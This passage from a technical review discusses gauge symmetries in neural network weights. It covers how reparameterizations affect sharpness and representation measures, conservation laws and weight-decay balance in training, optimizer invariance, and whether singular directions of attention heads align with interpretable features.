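1. Measure the size of a change (dB, dA) by tr((BᵀB)⁻¹dBᵀdB) + tr((AAᵀ)⁻¹dA dAᵀ). The factors G and G⁻¹ cancel in this expression, so equivalent changes to equivalent pairs have the same size.
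2. Remove the part of the change that only moves along the orbit.
3. Follow the rest along a geodesic, which is the counterpart of a straight line for this measure of size. For single numbers x and y, this means multiplying both by the same steadily growing factor. No exact formula for matrices is known, so the method uses a second-order approximation.
4. Search for the change of limited size that raises the loss most.

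Another measure of size is ‖dB A‖² + ‖B dA‖², the sum of the squared effects of dB and dA on the product BA. The adaptive rule still applies to weights outside the attention layers.

Da Silva and colleagues compared each measure with the generalization gap in three collections of models. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two quantities order the same way minus the share they order oppositely:

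| Models | Adaptive | Geodesic, first measure of size | Geodesic, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 small linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 image classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The corrected measure has the stronger correlation in every row. On ImageNet, it ranks about 85% of the pairs in the opposite order to the generalization gap, compared with about 70% for adaptive sharpness. The BERT result is less certain because, with 35 unrelated models, Kendall's correlation would vary by about 0.12 by chance alone, and the models' gaps differ by less than one percentage point.

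A larger problem is that the correlation between sharpness and generalization changes sign between tasks. Among image classifiers, the sharpest generalize best, contrary to the usual hypothesis, but among BERT models the flattest do. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure's use for prediction, since nobody yet knows which sign to expect on a new task.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence that gauge freedom caused the earlier failures, because it compares different networks rather than equivalent versions of one network, and the new measure changes more than the treatment of the orbit. Da Silva and colleagues describe the higher-order terms of the geodesic as crucial, but when they switched off parts of the method on the BERT models, the new measure of size mattered much more than the second-order correction to the path. A direct test would randomly rewrite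 each model without changing its function and check how much the adaptive measure's correlation varies.

### Cosines, neighbours and component counts

Cain applied the rewriting test to the hidden vectors of two small networks, multiplying the last hidden vector by an invertible matrix D and the classifier matrix after it by D⁻¹. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. For each image, Cain also listed the ten others with the most similar hidden vectors, before and after the rewrite. The average Jaccard overlap (the number of entries in both lists divided by the number of distinct entries across the two) was 0.72. Cain takes this to mean that 28% of neighbours changed, but an overlap of 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of 10, so the fraction that changed is closer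 to 16%.

A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, gave a similar overlap, with an average cosine change of 0.05. Cain then varied the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of D. At a ratio of 1, D is a rotation or reflection, apart from overall scale, so cosines do not change. At a ratio of 20, the average cosine change was 0.08, and the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of images.

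These rewrites go beyond the gauge freedom of a typical network. The weights of a ReLU layer can absorb only reordering and positive scaling, so a general D requires an extra matrix that the original architecture lacks. Uneven scaling still changes cosines, so Cain's main conclusion holds for such networks, though the effects may differ in size. The results do not carry over to the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, where the permitted changes of basis preserve cosines. Cain notes that normalization may restrict the choice of basis and leaves larger transformers to future work.

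Even a measurement that uses only the permitted rotations can go wrong. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tests parallel analysis, a method for estimating how many directions in a set of vectors carry real structure. The method shuffles the values of each coordinate separately across the vectors, which destroys correlations between coordinates. It then counts the leading eigenvalues of the original covariance matrix that are larger than those of the shuffled data.

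Rotation does not change the original eigenvalues but does change the shuffled ones. Suppose vectors with two coordinates vary only along the diagonal direction (1, 1), with covariance

```
[1 1]
[1 1]
```

The eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Shuffling a large sample makes the two coordinates nearly uncorrelated, which gives reference eigenvalues close to 1, so the method counts one component. Rotating the data to align the diagonal with the first axis puts all the variation in one coordinate. Shuffling that coordinate leaves its variance at 2, so no eigenvalue exceeds its reference and the method counts no components.

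Karasan applied such rotations to five language models, adjusting their weights to match. In one version of the test, the component count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts, although the original eigenvalues were the same. The method was part of a classifier that decides whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question, and a median of 26% of the classifier's decisions changed. Repeating the random shuffling without rotating the model changed none of 1,200 decisions, so randomness in the method was not the cause. Alternative scores that do not depend on rotations stayed the same and separated texts with the evidence from texts without it about equally well.

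### Exact and approximate equality

Rounding makes the outputs of the original and rewritten networks differ slightly. Single-precision arithmetic has a relative rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per operation. In Kim's 66 text-classifier audits, the output scores of the two versions never differed by more than 0.000015, and no prediction changed. Cain's largest differences were similar.

Next-token prediction is more sensitive to small numerical differences because the model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and two of them can be almost tied. In one audit of GPT-2 Large, the most likely next token changed in one of 2,032 predictions (0.0492%), although the output scores differed by less than 0.0001. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores differed by up to 0.0065 without changing any prediction, so the size of the difference alone does not determine whether a prediction changes. Even one change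 can matter in generated text because every later token depends on it.

Rounding cannot explain Kim's other results. The gradient norms changed by factors of two to three, while the average of the score that multiplies weight norms by gradient norms changed by at most 0.0003%. To keep rounding small, Kim switched off TF32, a faster but less precise mode of graphics processors. Simple rescalings can avoid rounding errors if the scales are powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent of a stored number, so the outputs stay identical to the last digit unless a number becomes too large or too small to store. Rounding errors can't be avoided this way for a general G, and they grow if G stretches some directions much more than others.

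A looser version of the experiment preserves accuracy but not the function. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, examine metrics meant to measure a layer's quality from its weights alone. Some are norms, which rescaling a ReLU network can make arbitrarily large or small. Another metric, α, is the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and its supporters expect values between 2 and 6 in well-trained layers. Rescaling the whole matrix does not change α, so Mason-Williams and colleagues instead reset individual layers to their values before training. In many of 100 small digit classifiers, resetting a middle layer left accuracy high but moved α far outside the expected range.

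This is good evidence against α as a measure of quality. It does not show that α depends on coordinates, because resetting a layer is not a gauge transformation and can change individual outputs. For a single attention head, however, the dependence follows from algebra. A suitable G makes all singular values of the head's query matrix equal, which removes any power law. A compensating change to the key matrix keeps the head's function the same.

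### Distances along an orbit

In all the exact rewriting experiments, the researcher decides how far to move along the orbit. Kim's theorem shows that every ranking of heads is possible, but not how likely each one is. If training always ended near the same point on each orbit, raw gradient norms could still give consistent rankings in practice. Comparing two separately trained networks does not directly test whether training does this, because the networks usually also compute different functions. The nearly equal norms in public checkpoints are only partial evidence, since they concern one of the r² dimensions of freedom in each factor pair.

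The two versions are also equivalent only as long as nobody trains them further. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on the pair (cB, A/c) changes the product, to first order, by

−η(c²BD_A + D_B A/c²),

which depends on c. In the text-classifier audits, rewriting made this change larger by a median factor of about 17. The common optimizer AdamW adjusts its steps to the size of past gradients but does not remove the dependence. In one layer of RoBERTa, Kim converted AdamW's stored averages correctly to the new coordinates, and the next step still changed the product 3.5 times as much as in the original version and in a noticeably different direction (cosine 0.68). The position on the orbit can therefore influence which function a training run reaches.

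## Where training leaves the factors

Experiments that rewrite the factors can place a pair anywhere on its orbit, so they do not show where training leaves it. Part of the end point can be calculated exactly for an idealized form of training.

### A quantity that training conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let the loss depend on B and A only through M = BA, and let Z be its gradient with respect to the entries of M. By the chain rule, the factors move according to

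dB/dt = −ZAᵀ and dA/dt = −BᵀZ.

The two sides of the balance condition then change at the same rate:

d(BᵀB)/dt = −(BᵀZAᵀ + AZᵀB) = d(AAᵀ)/dt.

The imbalance Δ = BᵀB − AAᵀ therefore stays constant, whatever the data. When the factors are single numbers x and y, this constant is x² − y². With the loss ½(xy − 1)², a run that starts at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), where xy = 1 and x² − y² = 4. A run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1).

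Since Δ is symmetric, it contains r(r + 1)/2 independent numbers, or 2,080 for r = 64. The orbit has 4,096 dimensions, so the law does not constrain the other 2,016, which is the dimension of the rotation group. Nguyen and Montúfar give a small example with two 2 × 2 factors, which have four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws, because the rotation adds none. Gradient flow always moves at right angles to the orbit, but such moves can still add up to a rotation, much as a car that cannot slide sideways can still parallel park. How far the factors rotate depends on the path, and therefore on the data.

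In a RoPE head, the same calculation gives only one conserved number per rotation plane for the query-key pair: the squared norm of the query block minus that of the key block. The full conservation law still holds for the value-output pair.

### Weight decay removes the imbalance

Weight decay adds (λ/2)(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²) to the loss, which contributes −λB and −λA to the motion of the factors. The imbalance then satisfies dΔ/dt = −2λΔ, so

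Δ(t) = e^(−2λt) Δ(0).

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that weight decay drives the factors towards balance exponentially fast and that every stationary point is exactly balanced. It gives similar results for momentum and for AdamW's decoupled weight decay.

The blog post *When Equivalent Weights Train Differently* points out that decay alone would not improve the relative balance, because it shrinks BᵀB and AAᵀ by the same factor. The balance improves because the loss gradient rebuilds the product by adding the same matrix to both, while decay shrinks the old difference between them.

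Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Kobayashi and colleagues report that GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 were trained with λ = 0.1. With that value, 100,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.0003 would reduce the imbalance to e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, of its initial size. A fine-tuning run of 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.01 would reduce the imbalance by only 0.4%.

Weight decay also changes the product. In a simple linear network that Kobayashi and colleagues solve exactly, it subtracts λ from each singular value and sets those below λ to zero. A head that loses rank this way gains gauge freedom. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that in the 1-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2, the default decay leaves the QK and OV products near full rank, while a decay of 1.0 roughly halves the rank of the QK product.

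### LoRA starts out unbalanced

A LoRA adapter starts with B = 0 and a random A₀, so the difference Δ = BᵀB − AAᵀ starts at −A₀A₀ᵀ. Without weight decay, gradient flow preserves Δ, so AAᵀ = BᵀB + A₀A₀ᵀ throughout training.

If the rows of A₀ are orthonormal, BᵀB and AAᵀ have the same eigenvectors, and each singular value σ of the product splits into a strength β in B and a strength α in A, with αβ = σ and α² − β² = 1. For σ = 10, α = 3.24 and β = 3.08, which are nearly balanced. For σ = 0.1, α = 1.005 and β = 0.0995, a ratio of about ten to one. The weakest directions of an adapter are therefore the least balanced, and weight decay in a short fine-tuning run is too weak to change that.

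### What real optimizers do to the law

With a finite learning rate η, one step of gradient descent changes Δ by

η²(D_BᵀD_B − D_A D_Aᵀ),

where D_B and D_A are the factor gradients. The terms proportional to η cancel, so the law holds approximately when steps are small. For single numbers, each step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²(xy − 1)², which slightly reduces the imbalance. Momentum weakens the cancellation because it combines the current weights with gradients from earlier ones.

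Adam breaks the conservation law even for very small steps, because it divides each stored number's gradient by that gradient's typical size. In an idealized version, x and y move at the same speed, which conserves x − y instead of x² − y². The run from (2, 0) then ends near (2.41, 0.41).

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* measures this kind of drift for a simpler redundancy, the freedom to add the same vector to every unembedding vector. Gradient descent never changes the mean unembedding vector, because the softmax gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary. In a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the mean stayed at its initial value under plain gradient descent but grew by a factor of 1.19 over 8,000 steps under AdamW.

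### Balance in trained models

Kim measured the norms of paired matrices in every head of eight public checkpoints. The table gives the larger norm divided by the smaller, with the first two columns averaged over checkpoints:

| Pair | Median | 90th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 1.023 | 1.063 | 1.187 |
| Value-output | 1.093 | 1.170 | 1.429 |

These ratios correspond to the balancing scales between 0.837 and 1.077 in the rewriting experiments. The sample is narrow, with one image classifier and seven text classifiers, four of which are versions of RoBERTa.

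Kim also fine-tuned DistilBERT for three epochs with AdamW. Accuracy rose from 51% to 90%, but the median and maximum ratios stayed the same to three decimal places. Fine-tuning therefore seems to preserve whatever balance pretraining leaves, at least at this low learning rate (0.00002).

Kim attributes the mild imbalance to the conservation law and a balanced start. Weight decay would have a similar effect, and the measurements cannot separate the two explanations.

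Equal norms are also a much weaker condition than balance, because individual directions can be substantially imbalanced even when the ratio of the norms is near 1. Suppose a 64-dimensional head reads from a stream of width 768, and the entries of W_Q and W_K are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution. Before any training, the two norms typically agree to within about half a percent, yet the difference between W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ is about 40% as large as either matrix.

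Researchers have published little on balance in current language models. None of Kim's eight checkpoints is a current language model, and the OLMo-2 study tracks rank but not balance. It is still unknown whether large models with RoPE and shared keys satisfy the full balance condition where it applies.

### Equivalent checkpoints train differently

Kim's test of a single AdamW step already showed that the position on the orbit affects later training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* proves that no standard optimizer keeps two rescaled copies of a model equivalent if both use the same learning rate. A matrix c times larger needs updates c times larger, but gradient descent makes them c times smaller, and Adam leaves them about the same size. To compensate, AdamW would need a separate learning rate, weight decay and stabilizing constant for each rescaled matrix.

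For example, when the loss is (xy)²/2, one Adam step from (1, 1) and one from (c, 1/c) give products xy that differ by η(c + 1/c − 2). The difference is 0.081 for c = 10 and learning rate η = 0.01.

In the paper's main test, the researchers rescaled the paired matrices of a language model with 124 million parameters and resumed training. The validation loss hardly changed at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than in the control run. Periodically equalizing the norms of the two matrices in each pair brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the control. In runs without an artificial imbalance, equalizing made almost no difference, so the scale imbalance that arises naturally in these models seems too small to matter for training.

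### Updates that ignore the gauge

An optimizer can avoid the problem if its update to the product depends only on the product. Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, derive such an update for adapters from Muon, an optimizer that sets all nonzero singular values of each update to one. Let msign denote that operation, and let Π_B and Π_A be the projections from Kim's gradient score. To first order, LoRA-Muon changes the product by

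−(η/2)[msign(ZΠ_A) + msign(Π_B Z)].

Z and both projections are the same everywhere on the orbit, so the update is too. The method computes the factor updates from the ordinary factor gradients and the inverse square roots of BᵀB and AAᵀ. The inverse square root of BᵀB does not exist at the usual LoRA start, where B = 0. With momentum, the update is the same across the orbit only if the stored averages are converted along with the factors.

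Cesista and colleagues tested the invariance by multiplying one random starting factor by 9 and dividing the other by 9. They then compared runs with and without rebalancing at every step. Rebalancing changed LoRA-Muon's validation loss by 0.00005, which is indistinguishable from zero. It changed the loss by 0.020 for Spectron, a low-rank optimizer whose step size depends on the factor norms.

In another comparison, with equal compute, rank-32 LoRA-Muon reached an average loss of 1.776 over six seeds, and ordinary Muon on full matrices reached 1.789. This small advantage is weak evidence about gauge invariance, because the low-rank runs also took more steps. All the experiments used small models trained on Shakespeare.

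*Dead-Direction Conditioners* instead modifies existing optimizers. It splits each gradient into a part along the orbit and a part across it. It then applies Adam's adaptive scaling to the second part, using coordinates that rotate with the weights. For attention heads, these coordinates are the eigenvectors of W_QW_Qᵀ + W_KW_Kᵀ. The method covers rotations of a head's inner coordinates but not stretches.

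In the paper's main comparison, a 12-layer language model was trained for many epochs on the same 10 million tokens, and the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with the modified Adam and 5.88 with AdamW. The difference is large, but the setting deliberately provokes overfitting, and the modified Adam changes more than the treatment of the gauge. On synthetic tasks that isolated two rescaling symmetries, the modified Adam reduced drift along the orbit by factors of 14 and 65 but reached the same final loss as AdamW, so reducing the drift does not by itself produce a better network.

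The optimizers differ in which changes of the inner coordinates leave their update to the product unchanged:

| Optimizer | Rotation | Stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | unchanged | changes |
| AdamW | changes | changes |
| Muon | unchanged | changes |
| LoRA-Muon | unchanged | unchanged |

### Balance does not select a rotation

Even exact balance leaves the inner coordinates free to rotate. Weight decay cannot choose among the rotations because they all have the same norms.

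Suppose a head is trained by gradient descent, and the entries of its matrices start as independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance within each matrix. Rotating the inner coordinates gives an equally likely start, and gradient descent preserves the rotation throughout training, with or without momentum and weight decay. Every rotated version of the final head is therefore as likely as the one that training produced. The seventh query coordinate, for example, is no more likely to detect plural nouns than a random direction in the same space, even if the factors are perfectly balanced.

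This argument fails for Adam. Suppose one row of a factor has the gradient (3, 1). Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), about 27 degrees from the gradient. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along the first axis, Adam's step points along that axis too. The axes therefore influence training and could end up with a special role. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* proves that Adam's rule is compatible only with symmetries that permute coordinates (flipping signs is also harmless), but it does not measure whether trained heads favour their stored axes.

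There is some indirect evidence that the stored axes of trained heads are special. The paper mentions several compression methods that, like GaugeQuant, rotate the coordinates inside trained heads to even out the weights. If training left these coordinates at a random rotation, a further random rotation would have no effect on average, so the methods' success hints that training does not. But some of the methods optimize the rotation instead of drawing it at random, and they may benefit mainly from rotating the residual stream.

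A direct test would measure how unevenly a trained head's weights are spread over its inner coordinates, then compare the result with many copies of the head whose inner coordinates have been randomly rotated. A clear difference would be evidence that the optimizer favours certain axes, but those axes might not correspond to anything the head detects.

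## Whether singular directions match the model's features

The singular directions of a head's QK or OV product do not depend on how training split the product into factors. They may still explain nothing about the model, since even a random matrix has singular directions. Researchers hope these directions match features, which are directions in the residual stream that represent something, such as whether a token is a name. If they do, researchers could describe a head with a short list of what it reads and what it does in response.

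### Reading the directions as words

In 2022, researchers computed the SVD of each OV product in GPT-2 Medium, multiplied the output directions by the unembedding matrix, and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each direction. Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one late head, the lists for different directions covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices produced no such themes. The list for a head's first direction often contained just the most common tokens, and the lists from QK products were much less readable than those from OV products.

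Removing a direction associated with fire made the model less likely to predict "fire" after a suitable prompt, and had a larger effect than removing other directions of the same head. But removing a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

A commenter objected that singular directions are unstable when their singular values are close, as in the earlier example where a change of 0.5% turned them by 22.5 degrees. One of the researchers replied that the singular values in these heads fall roughly exponentially and that none are especially close to their neighbours. This only partly answers the objection, because stability depends on the size of the gaps relative to the noise in the weights.

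### A toy model with known features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when singular directions should match features. They call a feature aligned if it has a high cosine similarity with a singular vector of a head's QK product. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they first train a small model whose features are known.

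Each token in this model is a sum of feature vectors, and which features are present and their strengths are chosen at random. The model learns feature vectors that let it reconstruct both. At the same time, an attention head learns to attend when the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another.

With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one such pair, the trained head had a single large singular value, whose left and right singular directions matched the query and key features, respectively. In a larger test with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, all 40 features in the pairs aligned with singular directions, and pairs with higher target scores had larger singular values. Alignment persisted when Franco and colleagues varied the number of features, the head dimension and the context length. It failed when each feature appeared in less than about 4%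 of tokens, because complete pairs were then rare in the head's input.

In the experiments with several pairs, every pair had a different target score. This makes alignment easier, because equal scores would tend to give equal singular values, and the SVD could then return any rotation of the directions.

A smaller test used RoPE with four feature pairs, three whose scores did not depend on position and one whose score depended on the distance between the tokens. All four aligned with the singular directions of the QK product at distance zero. The three position-independent pairs ended up in slowly rotating planes, and the fourth ended up in the plane whose rotation speed matched its target.

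### What the theory covers

Suppose a head should attend when the query contains feature a and the key contains feature b. Let C_A be the sum of ffᵀ over all query features f, and C_B the corresponding sum for key features. Because features overlap, the best linear detector for a is C_A⁻¹a, which partly cancels the influence of the others. Franco and colleagues assume that the target scores come from multiplying two such detectors, which corresponds to the QK product

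P* = α(C_A⁻¹a)(C_B⁻¹b)ᵀ, with α > 0.

They prove that P* is the only QK product with the lowest possible loss. A head with this loss must reproduce the target attention weights on every input, so for each query, its scores can differ from the target scores only by a constant. For a head with product P, a query x and keys y₁, y₂ and so on, this gives

xᵀ(P − P*)(y_j − y₁) = 0.

Queries and differences between keys vary in all directions, so P = P*. The singular directions are therefore C_A⁻¹a and C_B⁻¹b, rescaled to length one. If the features are spread evenly, C_A and C_B are multiples of the identity, so the singular directions point along a and b.

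The target has rank one and is built from these detectors. The theorem therefore shows that training recovers them, but it doesn't show that heads in language models have such targets.

A second theorem covers features that are spread slightly unevenly. It measures the unevenness by the largest singular value of (D/N)C_A − I, where N is the number of features and D the number of dimensions, and likewise for C_B. If both sides are equally uneven, the bound rules out a right angle between feature and singular direction only when this number is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 Small, using the directions found by sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for features. Sparse autoencoders are networks that express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The values ranged from 10 to 55, depending on the layer, so the theorem doesn't constrain the angle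 in that model.

They tested such values in the toy model by fixing the features and stretching them along one random direction. The average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. In 10 dimensions, a random direction has an average best match of about 0.61 with ten perpendicular directions, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Multiplying the singular vectors by C_A, which undoes the C_A⁻¹ in the theorem, improved the match significantly.

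### Attention scores made of a few terms

In language models, researchers can test a consequence of alignment. The SVD splits the score between tokens x and y into one term per singular direction:

xᵀPy = σ₁(xᵀu₁)(v₁ᵀy) + … + σ_r(xᵀu_r)(v_rᵀy).

If features align with singular directions and a pair of tokens contains few features that matter to the head, only a few terms should be large.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used 256 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When a head put more than half of its attention on one token other than the first in the prompt, they discarded the largest set of terms with a sum of zero or less and counted the rest. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often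 just two or three. Ordinary text gave similarly low counts.

The remaining terms were consistent with what was known about the heads. A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one term. A head that detects repeated tokens used many, which makes sense because it has to compare whole vectors.

However, this way of counting exaggerates sparsity because large positive and negative terms can cancel. With terms of 5, 4, 3, −4 and −5, the score is 3 and the rule keeps only the 5, although all five terms are similar in size.

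The 2026 study uses a better measure, based on the absolute sizes of the terms. Franco and colleagues applied it to 12 heads of Pythia-160M, a small language model with published checkpoints from throughout training. They used one prompt from the same kind of task and subtracted the average score of the other tokens, since only differences between scores affect attention. The terms became more concentrated during training. This trend disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values cannot explain it.

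The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values. Keeping only the leading directions of a QK product could therefore discard the ones a head relies on most for a given task.

This is good evidence that singular directions are better coordinates than random ones for these heads, but it doesn't prove that each direction is a feature. Not every head showed strong sparsity, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may instead align with directions that are overrepresented among the features.

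Franco and Crovella also tested whether the selected directions affect behaviour. They either removed the part of an earlier head's output that lies in the directions a later head uses, or added that part a second time. Removing it usually made GPT-2 worse at choosing the right name, and adding it again made the model better, although these changes typically altered the length of the residual vector by less than 1%. When they traced the most frequent connections between heads, they found 11 of the 16 previously known heads that their method could reach, plus 10 others. Each intervention changed all of a head's selected directions at once, so the results are stronger evidence for small subspaces than for individual directions.

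### Selecting directions in known circuits

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) analyze single directions in GPT-2 Small. They compute the SVD of every QK and OV product and of both matrices in each neuron layer, then multiply each singular value by an adjustable mask between 0 and 1. They train the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while suppressing as many directions as possible. Outside the QK products, suppressed directions receive activations from a slightly different prompt that calls for a different answer, which keeps the later layers' inputs realistic.

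| Task | Directions suppressed | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, masked model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 91.3% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Completing a later year | 95.2% | not applicable | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the impact on the last two tasks as minimal. That fits the pronoun task, but 0.33 is a low exact-match score, even though many years would be correct completions. The trained masks preserved the predictions better than masks that kept the largest singular values or a random selection. Showing that the singular basis itself matters would also require comparing the trained masks with masks trained in a randomly rotated basis.

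They then interpreted individual directions of a head known to copy names. One QK direction averaged +3.52 for names and −4.44 for action words such as "went". Another had high values for names, especially at their first mention, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the prompt. A single head can therefore contain several interpretable directions, at least among those selected for discussion.

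In the pronoun task, the 2022 method's word lists were not enough to distinguish a direction that helped to choose a pronoun from one that hardly did. The top tokens of one OV direction were "herself", "Her" and "her", and its singular value of 22 was the largest of the eight pronoun directions that Ahmad and colleagues list. But the head's average activation along this direction was 0.755 in masculine contexts and 0.774 in feminine ones, so it hardly helped to choose a pronoun, and training set its mask close to zero. Another direction with a similar word list averaged −0.27 in masculine contexts and +0.65 in feminine ones, and its mask stayed at 1.

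To test the useful directions, the researchers replaced the activations along them with the averages for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" in masculine contexts, but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he" in feminine ones. Both rates reached 100% only when the researchers also multiplied the singular values by 5 or more. The results without amplification are more informative, because the change was added just before the unembedding matrix, where any vector that favours one pronoun over the other would make the model predict that pronoun if the vector were long enough.

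This study and the 2024 one both fold the query and key biases into the matrix before computing its SVD. Equivalent heads can then get different singular directions unless the redundant key bias is first set to zero.

### Concepts in an image model

The CLIP model maps images and text into a shared space, so words can describe directions in its image network. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes the OV products in the last four layers of a large CLIP model this way. Each layer has 16 heads of dimension 64, which gives 4,096 output directions across the four layers.

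They approximate each direction by a sum of a few concept vectors with positive coefficients, instead of listing the nearest words. They build the sum one concept at a time, choosing concepts that explain what is left of the direction and resemble those already chosen. One direction became a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone" and three similar phrases, and another became a mixture of winter scenes.

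Listing the nearest concepts gave coherent descriptions but reconstructed the directions poorly. Choosing concepts only for reconstruction improved it but made the descriptions less coherent, and the combined method fell in between. A language model rated the coherence of the descriptions, but the combined method rewards similar concepts, so a high rating partly reflects how it chooses them. Even 50 concepts did not fully reconstruct every direction, but replacing the last layer's directions with their reconstructions barely affected classification accuracy.

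The positive coefficients are also a problem because a head can write along a direction or against it, depending on the input, and the sum describes only one of these cases. In the 2022 experiments, for instance, a single direction had fire at one end and ice at the other.

The best evidence comes from editing the model. Waterbirds is a set of images that place land birds and water birds on both land and water backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes when the two do not match. The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. A language model picked out the directions whose concepts described backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues set their singular values to zero:

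| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The descriptions contain useful information, because removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy. The advantage over removing whole heads is much smaller.

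Other edits achieved less. Amplifying directions related to a task improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets. Removing directions associated with nudity and violence was meant to make the model return safe results for unsafe searches. It raised the success rate from 29.3% to 29.5% for text searches and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image searches. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%, respectively.

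Gentile and colleagues also compared CLIP before and after fine-tuning on flowers, pets or birds. The singular directions of the OV products hardly changed. Most singular directions of the difference between the old and new products had descriptions related to the new task, such as "alpine flowers" after fine-tuning on flowers.

### Features that are not perpendicular

Singular directions are always perpendicular to each other, but a model with more features than dimensions cannot make all its features perpendicular. Suppose a head matches query feature a₁ with key feature b₁ and a₂ with b₂, where

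a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (0, 1).

If both pairs are equally strong, the QK product is

```
a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ = [1 0.6]
                [0 0.8]
```

The leading left singular direction is (0.89, 0.45), exactly halfway between a₁ and a₂. The leading right singular direction is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between b₁ and b₂, even though b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular. The SVD therefore returns mixtures of the two rules the head implements. If the first pair were ten times as strong, the leading directions would lie within 4 degrees of a₁ and b₁, but the second left direction would still be about 37 degrees from a₂.

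Franco and colleagues reply that only the features a head uses need to be nearly perpendicular, and that training can make them so. In the toy model, these features became perpendicular to all the others, which crowded into the remaining dimensions. In one run, the first singular direction settled at around step 1,500 and the second at around step 4,000. The second feature then moved abruptly towards being perpendicular to the first. The researchers also prove that if a perpendicular arrangement gives the lowest possible attention loss, a penalty on overlap between features will select it.

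This reply is convincing for a single head trained together with its features. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads that share a residual stream, and a feature arrangement that suits one head may not suit another. Franco and colleagues leave the case of several heads to future work.

### More features than directions

A head of dimension 64 has at most 64 pairs of singular directions, but it may need to respond to more than 64 pairs of features. Franco and colleagues tested this with toy heads that had up to twice as many feature pairs as dimensions. The feature pairs with the highest target scores still got a singular direction each, while the least important ones shared the direction with the smallest singular value. The head could then confuse features from different pairs.

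Franco and Crovella suggest that each feature could instead be a combination of a few singular directions. Since there are many more combinations than directions, a head could then detect more than 64 subspaces. This would explain sparse scores but weaken the case for interpreting directions one at a time, because each could be part of several unrelated features. The low term counts in GPT-2 are compatible with both explanations.

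### The choice of inner product

In the SVD, two directions are perpendicular if their ordinary dot product is zero. Folding the normalization gains into the weights, as Franco and Crovella do, makes the SVD well defined, but it doesn't show that the ordinary dot product is appropriate for the model's features.

The theorem about a single feature pair suggests a way to recover the feature a from the left singular direction. That direction is proportional to C_A⁻¹a, so multiplying it by C_A gives a up to scale. In the theorem's setting, C_A is proportional to the covariance matrix of the query tokens, so one could estimate it from activations without knowing the features. This estimate works only if features occur independently and equally often, which is unlikely in a language model.

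With several pairs, correcting the directions after the SVD is not enough, because the SVD has already made them perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. One could instead compute the SVD of C_A^½PC_B^½, whose singular values stay the same under any invertible change of the residual basis. This still requires the features to be perpendicular, but after whitening.

### Choosing pieces by their function

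Parameter decomposition does not require directions to be orthogonal. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and trains them so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. It chooses these matrices by what they do in the network, so they can overlap. The interpretability company Goodfire introduced one version, adversarial parameter decomposition, in 2026.

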